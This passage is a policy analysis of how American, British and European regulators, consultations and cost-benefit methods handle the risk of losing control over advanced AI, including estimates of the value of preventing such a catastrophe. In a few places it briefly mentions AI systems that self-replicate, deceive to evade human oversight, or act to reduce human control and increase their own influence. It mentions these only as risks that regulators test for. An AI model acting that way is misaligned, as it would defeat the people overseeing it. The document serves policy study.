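President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", on 31 January 2025. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to withdraw the 2023 Circular and restore the 2003 one, which the office did on 12 February, according to the White House list of memoranda. In April the office also withdrew its companion guidance on federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 version, according to its *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). In February 2026, Cordes treated the 2003 Circular as current and said it still provided useful guidance.

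The executive order's repeal requirement probably matters more than the choice of Circular. An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, so Ashworth (2025), in *Sneak Preview*, calls it the "10-for-1" order. The savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of all new rules, minus these savings, had to be well below zero.

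A rule's benefits do not affect the required offset, even when everyone accepts them and agrees on their size. Under the order, the agency in the invented example would have to find $50 million of savings elsewhere whether its testing rule saved 100 lives a year or none.

But the order treats present harms the same way. An agency proposing a rule against AI fraud would also need ten repeals, even with excellent data on losses. The order therefore gives agencies no reason to favour rules on fraud over rules on loss of control, except perhaps that repeals are limited and agencies will use them for the rules they can defend most easily.

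The order exempts rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions. An agency might therefore avoid the offset by treating loss of control as a matter of national security. That would be harder with discrimination or misleading chatbots, so the exemption may favour rules on the more extreme risk.

### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models report to it every three months (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have applied to anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired a computing cluster above a set size, or planned to do either within six months. After a company gave notice, the bureau would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days.

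The questions would have covered the company's training plans, how it protected its models from theft, and the results of its red teaming. They would have addressed loss of control by asking for results on whether a model could copy or spread itself. The bureau's definition of the models it was concerned about also included those capable of "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

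The bureau classed the proposal as a significant rule. These are its estimates of the effects:

| Effect | Official estimate |
|---|---|
| Companies above the thresholds | 0 to 15 |
| Time spent on reports, all companies together | 5,000 hours a year |
| Cost in dollars | None given |
| Benefits in dollars, or in accidents or deaths avoided | None given |
| Effect on small businesses | Not significant |
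| Lost innovation | None given |

With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year on reporting, or 83 hours a quarter. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million a year. Even at $1,000 an hour, it would be $5 million, a fortieth of the $200 million threshold for a full analysis. By that measure, the bureau was not required to calculate the value of the rule's benefits.

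Legal requirements explain the figures it did give. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate how long people will spend supplying information to the government, and another law requires them to consider the effect on small businesses. No similar law required the bureau to estimate how likely a model was to escape human control. An official who just completes the required paperwork can therefore produce a record with figures for companies' costs and none for safety, whatever the official or the president thinks about innovation.

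The bureau described the benefits in four main ways. The information would help the government:

- judge whether American companies were developing the models that the defence industry needed, and whether to stimulate more development;
- find out whether the models were safe and reliable enough for uses where an accident could injure or kill people;
- check that they were secure against cyberattacks;
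- prepare for hostile states or groups using them to develop weapons and other dangerous technologies.

Self-replication appears under the last of these, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The bureau asked companies to test for this ability, which is relevant to loss of control, but justified the request mostly by citing what hostile people might do with it. It mentioned accidents separately and did not discuss systems that people could not bring back under control.

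The law again seems to have influenced which dangers officials discussed. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. It therefore had good reason to describe every benefit as a benefit to defence, much as the European Commission described the AI Act's benefits in terms of the single market. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), also said that the rule would help the Commerce Department assess "defense-relevant capabilities".

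In its proposal, the bureau treated the competitiveness of American industry as a reason for collecting the information, and did not present safety as requiring the country to give up innovation. It still put no figure on any safety benefit. British officials had also put no figures on safety benefits, in a document that openly stated a trade-off between safety and innovation. One proposal can't rule out that the framing affects what regulators measure, but the framing isn't needed to explain the missing figures here.

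The argument about innovation came from critics such as ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected that reporting could burden open-source projects disproportionately and hold back their innovation. It also argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since a model trained with less of it may be more dangerous. The bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours did not account for the possible harm to open-source projects. If companies changed their research to stay below the threshold, the rule could cost much more than the reporting itself.

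The bureau named loss of control as a risk and proposed a duty that would help to measure it, but did not price it. The duty depended on an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its proposal.

### Government action that needs no assessment

The bureau had already collected much of the information before it published the proposal. On 26 January 2024, more than seven months earlier, it had used its existing powers under the Defense Production Act to send a mandatory survey to companies developing advanced models. The proposal was to make such reporting a regular duty. The government could therefore obtain information about dangerous abilities without first writing a new rule or estimating the information's value.

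Circular A-4 applies only to formal rule-making by agencies, which Phillips-Robins describes as just part of their work. A president can sign an executive order without a cost-benefit analysis, as Biden did in 2023 and Trump did in June 2026 with the order on innovation and security. Companies can also agree to safety tests voluntarily, in which case there is no rule to assess.

The Commerce Department normally sends important export rules to the White House for review, but it can also restrict exports of a product by writing to an individual company. Such a letter can affect billions of dollars in sales, yet it is not a rule and needs no published estimate of costs and benefits.

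The Circular also does not cover legislation, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 in California had to pass a federal cost-benefit test. The state legislature's fiscal analyses estimate only how much a bill would cost the state's own budget. They include expenses such as a new office or extra work for the attorney general, but leave out the value of preventing a catastrophe and most of the costs to AI companies.

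Much American action on advanced AI has come through these routes, which did not require officials to put a monetary value on any risk. A president or legislature that took loss of control seriously could act on expert advice alone. If they did not take it seriously, they could ignore the risk, and critics would have no assessment in which to point out the omission.

The lack of an assessment also means nobody has to write down how large the risk might be. Phillips-Robins wanted the president to order agencies to send the White House a yearly plan covering any catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates of each one's likelihood and severity. Agencies would have to state how uncertain the estimates were and propose ways to reduce the risks. They would then have estimates to debate before anyone proposed a rule.

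## What consultations asked and what respondents said

Loss of control enters the official record through a consultation only if the questions allow respondents to raise it, someone does, and officials keep the point in their summary.

### The questions in the British consultation

Between March and June 2023, the British government asked 33 questions about its AI white paper.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
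|---|---|---|
| Principles for AI | 6 | Will they "cover the risks posed by AI technologies"? |
| Legal duty on regulators | 2 | Would another legal measure work better? |
| Central team | 6 | What would help businesses "confidently innovate"? |
| Monitoring | 3 | Does the approach strike "the right balance"? |
| Regulators' abilities | 3 | What support would regulators need? |
| Tools for trustworthy AI | 1 | Which tools would most help organisations? |
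| Final thoughts | 1 | Are there "missed opportunities, flaws, and gaps"? |
| Legal responsibility | 4 | How do businesses manage AI risk now? |
| Foundation models | 3 | Is measuring computing power useful? |
| Sandboxes | 4 | Which kind would best support innovation? |

Five of the questions mention innovation or innovators, and five mention risks or harms. None of the questions mentions extreme risks or people losing control of AI.

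The government asked whether its approach struck "the right balance" between helping innovation, addressing known risks it had prioritised, and keeping the rules suitable for later technology. Half of those who answered agreed and over a third disagreed, but the figures don't show whether those who disagreed wanted stricter or looser rules. According to the official summary, some respondents thought the emphasis on innovation, growth and jobs would leave too little attention for risks such as bias and discrimination. Their concern resembles the view that the framing distorts regulation, except that they were worried about present harms.

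The government also asked whether its principles would cover AI's risks "when implemented effectively", a condition that made it hard to disagree. A majority agreed, and those who disagreed mostly doubted that regulators would have the powers or resources to implement the principles.

### Who raised severe risks in Britain

The UK government received 409 written replies and kept 359 after removing blanks, spam and duplicates. Most came from companies, trade unions and trade associations, followed by individuals and then research groups. The published names include Microsoft and the British Pest Control Association.

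Officials mostly used roughly defined terms to report how many respondents gave each answer. "Some" means between a tenth and a fifth of those who answered a question, "a small number" means fewer than ten people, and "a few" falls between the two. The summaries of the 33 questions mention existential risk once, as a concern that "a few" respondents raised when asked for final thoughts. Only 275 replies followed the questions closely enough for officials to count, so "a few" probably means between 10 and 27 people.

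The other 84 replies came by email and did not follow the questions. Officials used them in the written summaries but left them out of the counts. That could bias the counts, because people who reject a consultation's terms are less likely to fill in its form. Carnegie UK (2023), a charity that had campaigned for online safety law, declined to go through the white paper line by line and criticised the "pro-innovation" approach as a whole. It wanted the government to follow the precautionary principle, under which officials act on a possible serious harm before scientists can assess the risk with confidence. The version it favoured would usually let companies keep selling a product while evidence accumulated. Carnegie UK drew its examples from online harms, food scares and workplace safety, but the argument applies at least as well to loss of control over AI. The official summaries do not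 mention the precautionary principle.

The three questions on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, were the most likely place for respondents to discuss advanced AI. But the first was about the difficulty of deciding who is legally responsible when something goes wrong, and many replies kept to that subject. Nearly a quarter of respondents said foundation models make responsibility hard to determine, and around a fifth worried about how the models use data. Half thought computing power was a poor basis for deciding which models need rules. A few supported moratoriums, bans or limits, and a few mentioned compulsory kill switches in reply to other questions. Officials did not record which danger these respondents had in mind, though such measures would be natural remedies for loss of control.

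The government's response of February 2024 discusses loss of control despite how little respondents mentioned it. Its section on "autonomy risks" includes AI agents that might "actively reduce human control and increase their own influence". The government called the likelihood of these risks debated and said its new AI Safety Institute had begun testing for dangerous capabilities. In this section it cited its own discussion paper and recent research, not the consultation. Ministers had also hosted the first AI Safety Summit since the consultation. Respondents may have had more influence on a related proposal for binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, which the government said it was exploring in response to their "repeated calls".

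The government still used the language of balance. It said it would not "rush to regulate", because the wrong measures might "insufficiently balance addressing risks and supporting innovation", and it put off legislation until it understood the risks better. British officials named loss of control as a risk and started testing for it despite this framing, but they used the framing to justify waiting before imposing a duty.

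### What respondents found missing from the British figures

Officials asked eight questions about the impact assessment and received 64 written replies. They wanted evidence on four estimates: how many businesses the rules would affect, whether companies that use AI would pay less than those that produce it, what it would cost to learn the rules, and what it would cost to comply. They also asked about the cost of the central team, but not for help valuing the harm that regulation would prevent, although respondents could have offered this in response to a general request for evidence.

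The first question was whether the assessment's case for regulation covered current and future harms. More than half of respondents said it did not fully cover them. Nearly half said it did not adequately address all risks, and many of these said it overlooked unexpected harms or "existential and systemic risks". Only a few warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation. Almost half of the written replies to the last question said AI's effects were much larger and more harmful than the assessment implied.

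Severe risks are therefore much more prominent in these 64 replies than in the answers about the white paper. The most likely reason is that officials had asked directly whether any harms were missing. The respondents may also have been unusual, since few people volunteer to comment on an 84-page economic document. Because officials grouped existential risks with unexpected and systemic ones, it is unclear how many respondents meant loss of control.

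The assessment had counted bans on AI systems as a cost. About a third of respondents who explained their answers on this point said some systems threaten society and should be banned, and they saw a ban as a benefit.

Hardly anyone seems to have supplied better figures. A couple of respondents said the estimated cost of learning the rules, £2.7 million to £33.7 million, was too low. A slight majority disagreed with the estimates for the central team, often because they thought the estimates were too high. Others said AI was too uncertain for any estimate. The official summary contains no alternative figure for costs or harm.

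### The European list of concerns

The European Commission took a different approach in its 2020 consultation on an AI white paper. It gave respondents a list of harms and asked how important each was, from 1 to 5. EDRi's *Consultation Response* (2020), the reply of a network of digital rights groups, reproduces the list:

- AI may endanger safety.
- AI may breach fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression.
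- The use of AI may lead to discrimination.
- AI may take actions that nobody can explain.
- AI may make it harder for people who suffer harm to obtain compensation.
- AI is not always accurate.

Loss of control is missing from the list, even though nobody had to weigh these harms against innovation. The fourth item comes closest, but it concerns explaining what a system did rather than being able to stop it. The Commission's omission is hard to attribute to trade-off language, as was the same omission in its impact assessment a year later.

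A box for other concerns followed, which EDRi used to object to governments using AI in sensitive public services without democratic oversight. A respondent could have written about loss of control there, but it would not have received a score like the six listed concerns, so the Commission could not have included it in its ranking.

The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports on 1,215 survey replies and more than 400 position papers. It lists "a loss of control or choice" among the extra risks that people raised in their answers about liability. The phrase appears in a sentence about profiling, manipulation and automated decisions, so the respondents probably meant people losing control over their own choices. A researcher searching for the phrase might mistake it for a mention of losing control of AI systems.

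People who study extreme risks did take part. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) replied on behalf of researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*. GovAI, a research group concerned with advanced AI, also replied. Its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* opened by arguing that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that the European AI industry needs to flourish. The group may have believed this was the best argument for safety, or may have chosen it because the Commission's white paper was largely about trust. If it chose the argument to fit the white paper, a consultation could affect how people describe a risk even when they are free to raise it.

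The Commission also compared groups of respondents. The gap between large companies and small and medium-sized ones was wide.

| Position | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs new legislation | 11% | 41% | 42% |
| Limit compulsory rules to high-risk uses | 63% | 53% | 43% |
| Revise EU product liability law to cover AI | 32% | 62% | 61% |

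The small companies that replied were about as keen on new legislation as respondents in general, even though politicians often mention small companies when warning that rules will stifle innovation. Large companies were the exception. In their position papers, businesses complained most about the unclear definition of "high-risk" and were the group most likely to raise compliance and paperwork. Civil society groups wrote mainly about fundamental rights and discrimination, and many wanted bans on uses such as identifying people by their faces in public places. Both groups argued mainly about uses of AI that already existed.

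### Ten thousand comments on the American plan

In February 2025, the White House asked the public to help shape its AI Action Plan. The *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, issued by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, stated that the plan would set out the actions "needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private innovation. People could comment on any AI topic, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), although the request specifically mentioned topics including data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement.

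The replies show that a government has little control over what people write about when it invites open comment. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, used AI to analyse all 10,068 submissions. Individuals sent 9,313 of them, and about 95% of those, roughly 8,800, concerned copyright. Over 90% of the individual comments were very short, negative and without policy substance. The White House (2025) said the number of comments "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

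IFP then took 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations, which it sorted into 20 topics. A recommendation could belong to several. These are its counts for eight of them:

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
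| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

Organisations made 605 recommendations for collecting evidence about AI's risks, even though the White House had asked about dominance and burdens. They proposed standard tests, compulsory reporting of malfunctions, and research into how models work. Much of this would help officials measure loss of control, but the category also covers every other risk. According to IFP, developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid the topic and concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries. These developers know more than anyone else about how their systems behave in testing, so the record loses more when they avoid the topic than when other respondents do.

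Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, coded the same comments by outlook. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague and had a language model give each of the remaining 9,583 up to two of six labels:

- **Accelerationists** want speed and fewer rules.
- **Responsible AI advocates** want fairness, transparency and accountability.
- **Open AI innovators** want open models and shared data.
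- **Safety advocates** want to reduce "long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI".
- **Public interest AI** supporters want to protect rights and share the benefits.
- **National security hawks** see AI as a strategic asset.

The researchers also read 45 submissions closely and found little safety advocacy from the technology industry. Anthropic, the notable exception, wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

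The labels only roughly indicate who cares about loss of control. Carvão and colleagues also counted Intel as a safety advocate, mainly for proposing secure hardware. They told the language model to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership over rival countries, so a writer who presented loss of control as a security threat might have received that label. Anthropic appears among both the safety advocates and the national security hawks. In a trial, two different language models agreed on the outlook of about 85% of comments, so a category as small as the safety advocates could contain many errors. The "civil society" group included JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and trade associations as well as thousands of individuals, so it is a poor guide to campaigners' views.

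The close reading shows more about why present harms dominate. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, opposed "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear" and wanted the government to punish actual misuse. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights listed wrongful arrests, refused loans and worse healthcare. Although the two disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, both directed officials towards harms that have already happened. The investors did so because they considered anything else speculation, and the civil rights groups because they were defending people who were already suffering.

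Business groups and companies supplied most of the figures the paper quotes. Microsoft said it was investing over $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce said 98% of small businesses used some kind of AI tool. Both figures give officials an idea of how much business a rule might disrupt, but neither is an estimate of what the rule would cost. The paper quotes no comparable figure from the civil rights groups.

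### What the American plan kept

The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, compared the White House's July 2025 plan with 755 comments from organisations. The plan took up their calls for AI education, more energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and industry. It contained no guidance on copyright, no new privacy protections and no general limits on high-risk uses of AI, though many organisations had asked for these. It also prioritised opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

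About 8,800 people had written about copyright, but the plan gave no guidance on it, so the number of comments is a poor measure of influence. The plan also left out privacy law and limits on high-risk uses, both of which deal with present harms. It supported more evaluation of AI systems' reliability and research into how they work so that people can control them better. This fits poorly with the view that a government preoccupied with innovation will favour present, countable harms over loss of control. Such research may have been acceptable because it helps companies sell AI as well as making it safer.

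### A request for rules that hinder AI

The next American consultation had a narrower purpose. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. There were six questions:

1. Which AI activities are federal rules holding back?
2. Which specific rules are the barriers in your sector?
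3. Which waivers, exemptions or similar tools could agencies use more?
4. How should the government change rules that can't accommodate AI?
5. Where rules are unclear, what kind of guidance would help?
6. Do organisational problems get in the way?

The office wrote that complete deregulation could not deliver the benefits of AI, and it wanted changes that preserved the purpose of existing rules. But it did not ask which rules prevent harm or where a rule is missing, so someone who followed the questions could describe only the burdens of regulation. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a group that campaigns for limited government, replied that older rules "can inadvertently hinder innovation".

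The notice also covers human oversight, the protection most closely tied to loss of control. The Office of Science and Technology Policy listed "prescriptive requirements for human oversight, review, intervention, or continuous supervision" among the assumptions in existing law that do not suit AI. Its examples were medical software and self-driving vehicles, where constant human supervision may add cost without making anyone safer. But an agency that drops the requirement for one kind of product may find it harder to impose on another.

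This is the clearest case among these consultations of the framing determining what officials could learn. But it does not show that they favoured one risk over another, because the office also listed existing rules on data and legal responsibility as possible obstacles, and those rules protect people from privacy breaches and other present harms.

### Meetings, form letters and unnamed replies

People choose whether to answer a consultation, and the British government warned that its sample might not represent public opinion. Officials counted every reply from the creative industries, though many were identical or nearly so. Americans for Prosperity sent one letter on behalf of what it called millions of activists. That letter would count the same as a single artist's complaint, so the number of replies doesn't measure how many people hold an opinion.

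Some discussion takes place outside the written replies. British officials held 19 round tables, 28 one-to-one meetings and other sessions, reaching 364 people. One round table was about AI safety. Participants at the academic events said that safety measures should take account of both immediate and long-term risks. The government published a summary of the round tables but did not say who argued for what in the private meetings.

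Michelle Donelan, the responsible minister, wrote in the foreword to the response that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported Britain's approach. Of the four, only Microsoft is on the published list of respondents. That list covers only the online survey, so the others may have replied by email or told ministers in person. The government did not publish the names of those who sent the 150 emailed replies, so nobody outside it can compare what these companies asked for with what they got.

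## How cost-benefit analysis can value an unlikely catastrophe

Very few respondents to the British consultation estimated the harm that AI rules would prevent. Some economists and philosophers think governments could calculate it. They think officials would spend far more on preventing AI disasters if they treated them the way they treat road accidents. If they are right, loss of control over AI would count heavily in policy decisions even if ministers kept talking about balancing safety and innovation.

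### The formula

The benefit of a rule that makes a disaster less likely is

cut in probability × deaths × value of a statistical life ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

The cut in probability is the chance of the disaster without the rule minus the chance with it. If a rule lowers the chance over a decade from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, the cut is 0.001 − 0.0008 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. This reduces the risk by a fifth, but the formula uses the absolute cut of 1 in 5,000.

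The deaths are those the disaster would cause among the people a government counts, who are usually its own residents.

Economists work out the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. British transport officials use a similar figure when they decide whether a safer road is worth building.

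The last term discounts later deaths. Suppose the rule above addresses a disaster that would kill a million people ten years from now. At Britain's usual rate of 3.5%, the benefit is

0.0002 × 1,000,000 × £2 million ÷ 1.035^10 = £284 million.

The formula assigns a monetary value only to deaths. Officials would have to add injuries and economic damage separately, and they have no standard value for a loss of control over AI that left people alive but powerless.

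### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They ask whether the deaths of people now alive are reason enough to act. They write partly against an argument popular among longtermists, people who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. These longtermists argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many voters don't regard the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss, and because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk.

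They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. None has ever happened, so they cannot use past frequencies. They point to near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology, but mostly rely on published estimates. The main ones come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over 100 years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The calculation then goes as follows:

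1. The chance of at least one of the three in a century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% a decade.
3. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%.
4. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average down to about 1%.

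By their reckoning, this is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period. With 340 million Americans and $10 million a life, cutting the ten-year chance of such a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth

0.001 × 5/9 × 340 million × $10 million = about $1.9 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that many measures available to governments would pass a cost-benefit test. Their examples for pandemics include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. For AI, they want more work on making systems follow human intentions, and they want deployment to be slow enough for proper testing.

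AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. Without it, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 1.85% to about 0.8% a decade, which would still justify a good deal of spending on the other two risks. But a regulator deciding on an AI rule needs the AI figure, which Shulman and Thornley call the most speculative. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The median answer in a survey of machine learning researchers was 5%, but Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded.

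The number of deaths is also uncertain. Ord's estimate for AI covers any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and the survey question included permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Some of those outcomes might kill far fewer than 5 billion people. A calculation that counts only deaths, and assumes 5 billion of them, would then overstate the value of preventing those outcomes, however bad they would be in other ways.

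In response to doubts about the risk estimates, Shulman and Thornley argue that the risk often only has to exceed some low value for a measure to be worth its cost. This is a good answer for cheap measures but less convincing for expensive ones, where a risk ten times smaller can reverse the result.

They also think longtermists should accept cost-benefit analysis as the basis of government policy, because it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy built on longtermism. The two approaches differ mainly on projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster. They think governments should fund these only as far as present voters are willing to pay.

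### Jones's model of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should give up to make AI less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of $10 million or more that US agencies routinely use for a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a person,

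which is more than a year of gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. The payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, so it makes sense to spread it over time. If the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, paying 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, provided the money works.

To allow for how well it works, Jones models a person who chooses between consuming now and spending to improve the chance of surviving. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

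*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, at $56,000 a year. Jones's low estimate of effectiveness is that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its size. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so even cautious assumptions justify spending almost 2% of income.

The full model uses these assumptions:

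| Assumption | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arises | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value given to future generations | None | None |

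In Jones's baseline case, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When Jones drew the inputs at random from their ranges, the best share averaged more than 8% and was at least 1% in most cases. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones works, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

These numbers depend heavily on the first and third rows. Jones reports the results for risks of 1% and 0.5%. The other results in this table come from solving the same equation for other risks.

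| Chance of extinction | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 23% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.3% | Under 3% |
| 0.2% | Nothing |

Spending stops being worthwhile if the risk falls to roughly 0.24%, or 1 in 400. Even at a 1% risk, it isn't worthwhile if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable danger. Nobody has measured how much it would remove. Jones acknowledges that the right amount to spend can be zero when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

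That zero applies to spending in general. Jones treats prevention as a single pool in which each extra dollar achieves a little less than the last, and even the first dollar has a limited effect. A cheap rule aimed at a known weakness might do far more per dollar, so it could be worth adopting even if the risk were well below 1 in 400.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Jones admits that nobody has good reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison makes spending large sums to reduce AI risk look less strange, but people in 2020 could watch the death toll rise, and they already knew that social distancing would slow the disease.

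### A break-even calculation for Britain's strictest option

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate how much a rule reduces the risk. Officials work out the cut that would cover its cost:

cut needed = net cost ÷ (deaths × value of a statistical life).

Option 3 in the British impact assessment would have created an AI regulator with mandatory rules, and its costs exceeded its priced benefits by £7.5 billion over ten years. British officials made no break-even calculation for it, so the one below is only an illustration. It takes their shortfall, a population of 67 million and £2 million a life. For an event that kills everyone in Britain, the cut needed is

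£7.5 billion ÷ (67 million × £2 million) = 0.000056, or about 1 in 18,000 over ten years.

The cut needed is larger for smaller disasters and also depends on the cost of the rule. The highest and lowest costs here come from the officials' own tests of their assumptions.

| Ten-year shortfall | Event kills everyone | Event kills 10% | Event kills 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4.4bn (fewer businesses respond) | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
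| £7.5bn (central estimate) | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 180 |
| £21.9bn (a third of AI systems are high-risk) | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 610 | 1 in 61 |

The central estimate comes to £112 for each person in Britain. Whether option 3 is worth it therefore depends on whether people would pay £112, or about £11 a year, to reduce their own chance of dying in an AI disaster by 1 in 18,000. Although the disaster would be enormous, the change in each person's risk is close to the small risks from which economists derive the value of a life.

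For an event that kills 1% of the population, option 3 would have to cut the probability over the decade by at least 1 in 180. If the probability is already below 1 in 180, option 3 fails even if it removes the danger completely.

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, or about 1.05% a decade, helps in judging whether a cut of 1 in 18,000 is large. If the event killed five in nine Britons, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, option 3 would break even at a cut of about 1 in 10,000, roughly 1% of Ord's ten-year risk. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the rule would have to remove nearly all of it. Much of the disagreement about whether such a rule is worthwhile is therefore about the probability of the event, which break-even analysis leaves the reader to estimate.

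### Whether one country's rule could achieve the cut

The weak point in this illustration is the assumption that a British rule could reduce the risk at all. The companies that build the most advanced AI are mostly based in the United States or China. Britain can set conditions for selling their products to British customers, but it has little power over what they train and test at home. An AI system that escaped human control in another country could harm people in Britain whether or not its developer had followed British law.

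Competition makes this worse. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the incentives of rival developers in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The model suggests that they will keep favouring speed until countries design ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global danger. A developer that slowed down to meet British rules might fall behind one that ignored them.

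Even rules in the United States, where many of the developers are, might achieve little. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which measures would make catastrophes such as loss of human control less likely. The experts had limited optimism about most legal measures.

Option 3 was also a poor fit for this risk, because most of the £7.5 billion would have paid for compliance by ordinary businesses, and little of that compliance would make an advanced system easier to control. A rule confined to a few developers would be much cheaper. If it cost £10 million a year for ten years, the discounted total would be about £83 million, and the rule would break even with a cut in risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. Someone seriously concerned about loss of control would therefore not necessarily favour the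 strictest option.

Britain could also reduce the risk indirectly, by testing a rule that larger countries later copy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a British law leads the United States to adopt the same one, and the American law would cut the risk by 1 in 100. The expected cut is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, enough for option 3 to break even if the event would kill everyone in Britain. These percentages are invented, and British rules could instead increase the risk by driving developers to countries with weaker supervision. The rules would then not be worthwhile, however highly the analysis valued a life.

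### Break-even analysis of research spending

Public spending on research partly avoids this problem, because developers anywhere can use a better method of controlling AI. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies break-even analysis to such spending. According to a summary on the discussion website Society Speaks (2026), the paper examines whether a major national investment could be justified under different plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An official who rejects one estimate of the danger can still see whether the investment makes sense under another.

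The same approach gives a rough check on Jones's conclusion. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years comes to $3.1 trillion before discounting. If extinction would kill 340 million Americans, and each life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 1,100. That is roughly a tenth of the 1% risk Jones assumes. A $10 billion research programme would break even with a reduction of only 1 in 340,000.

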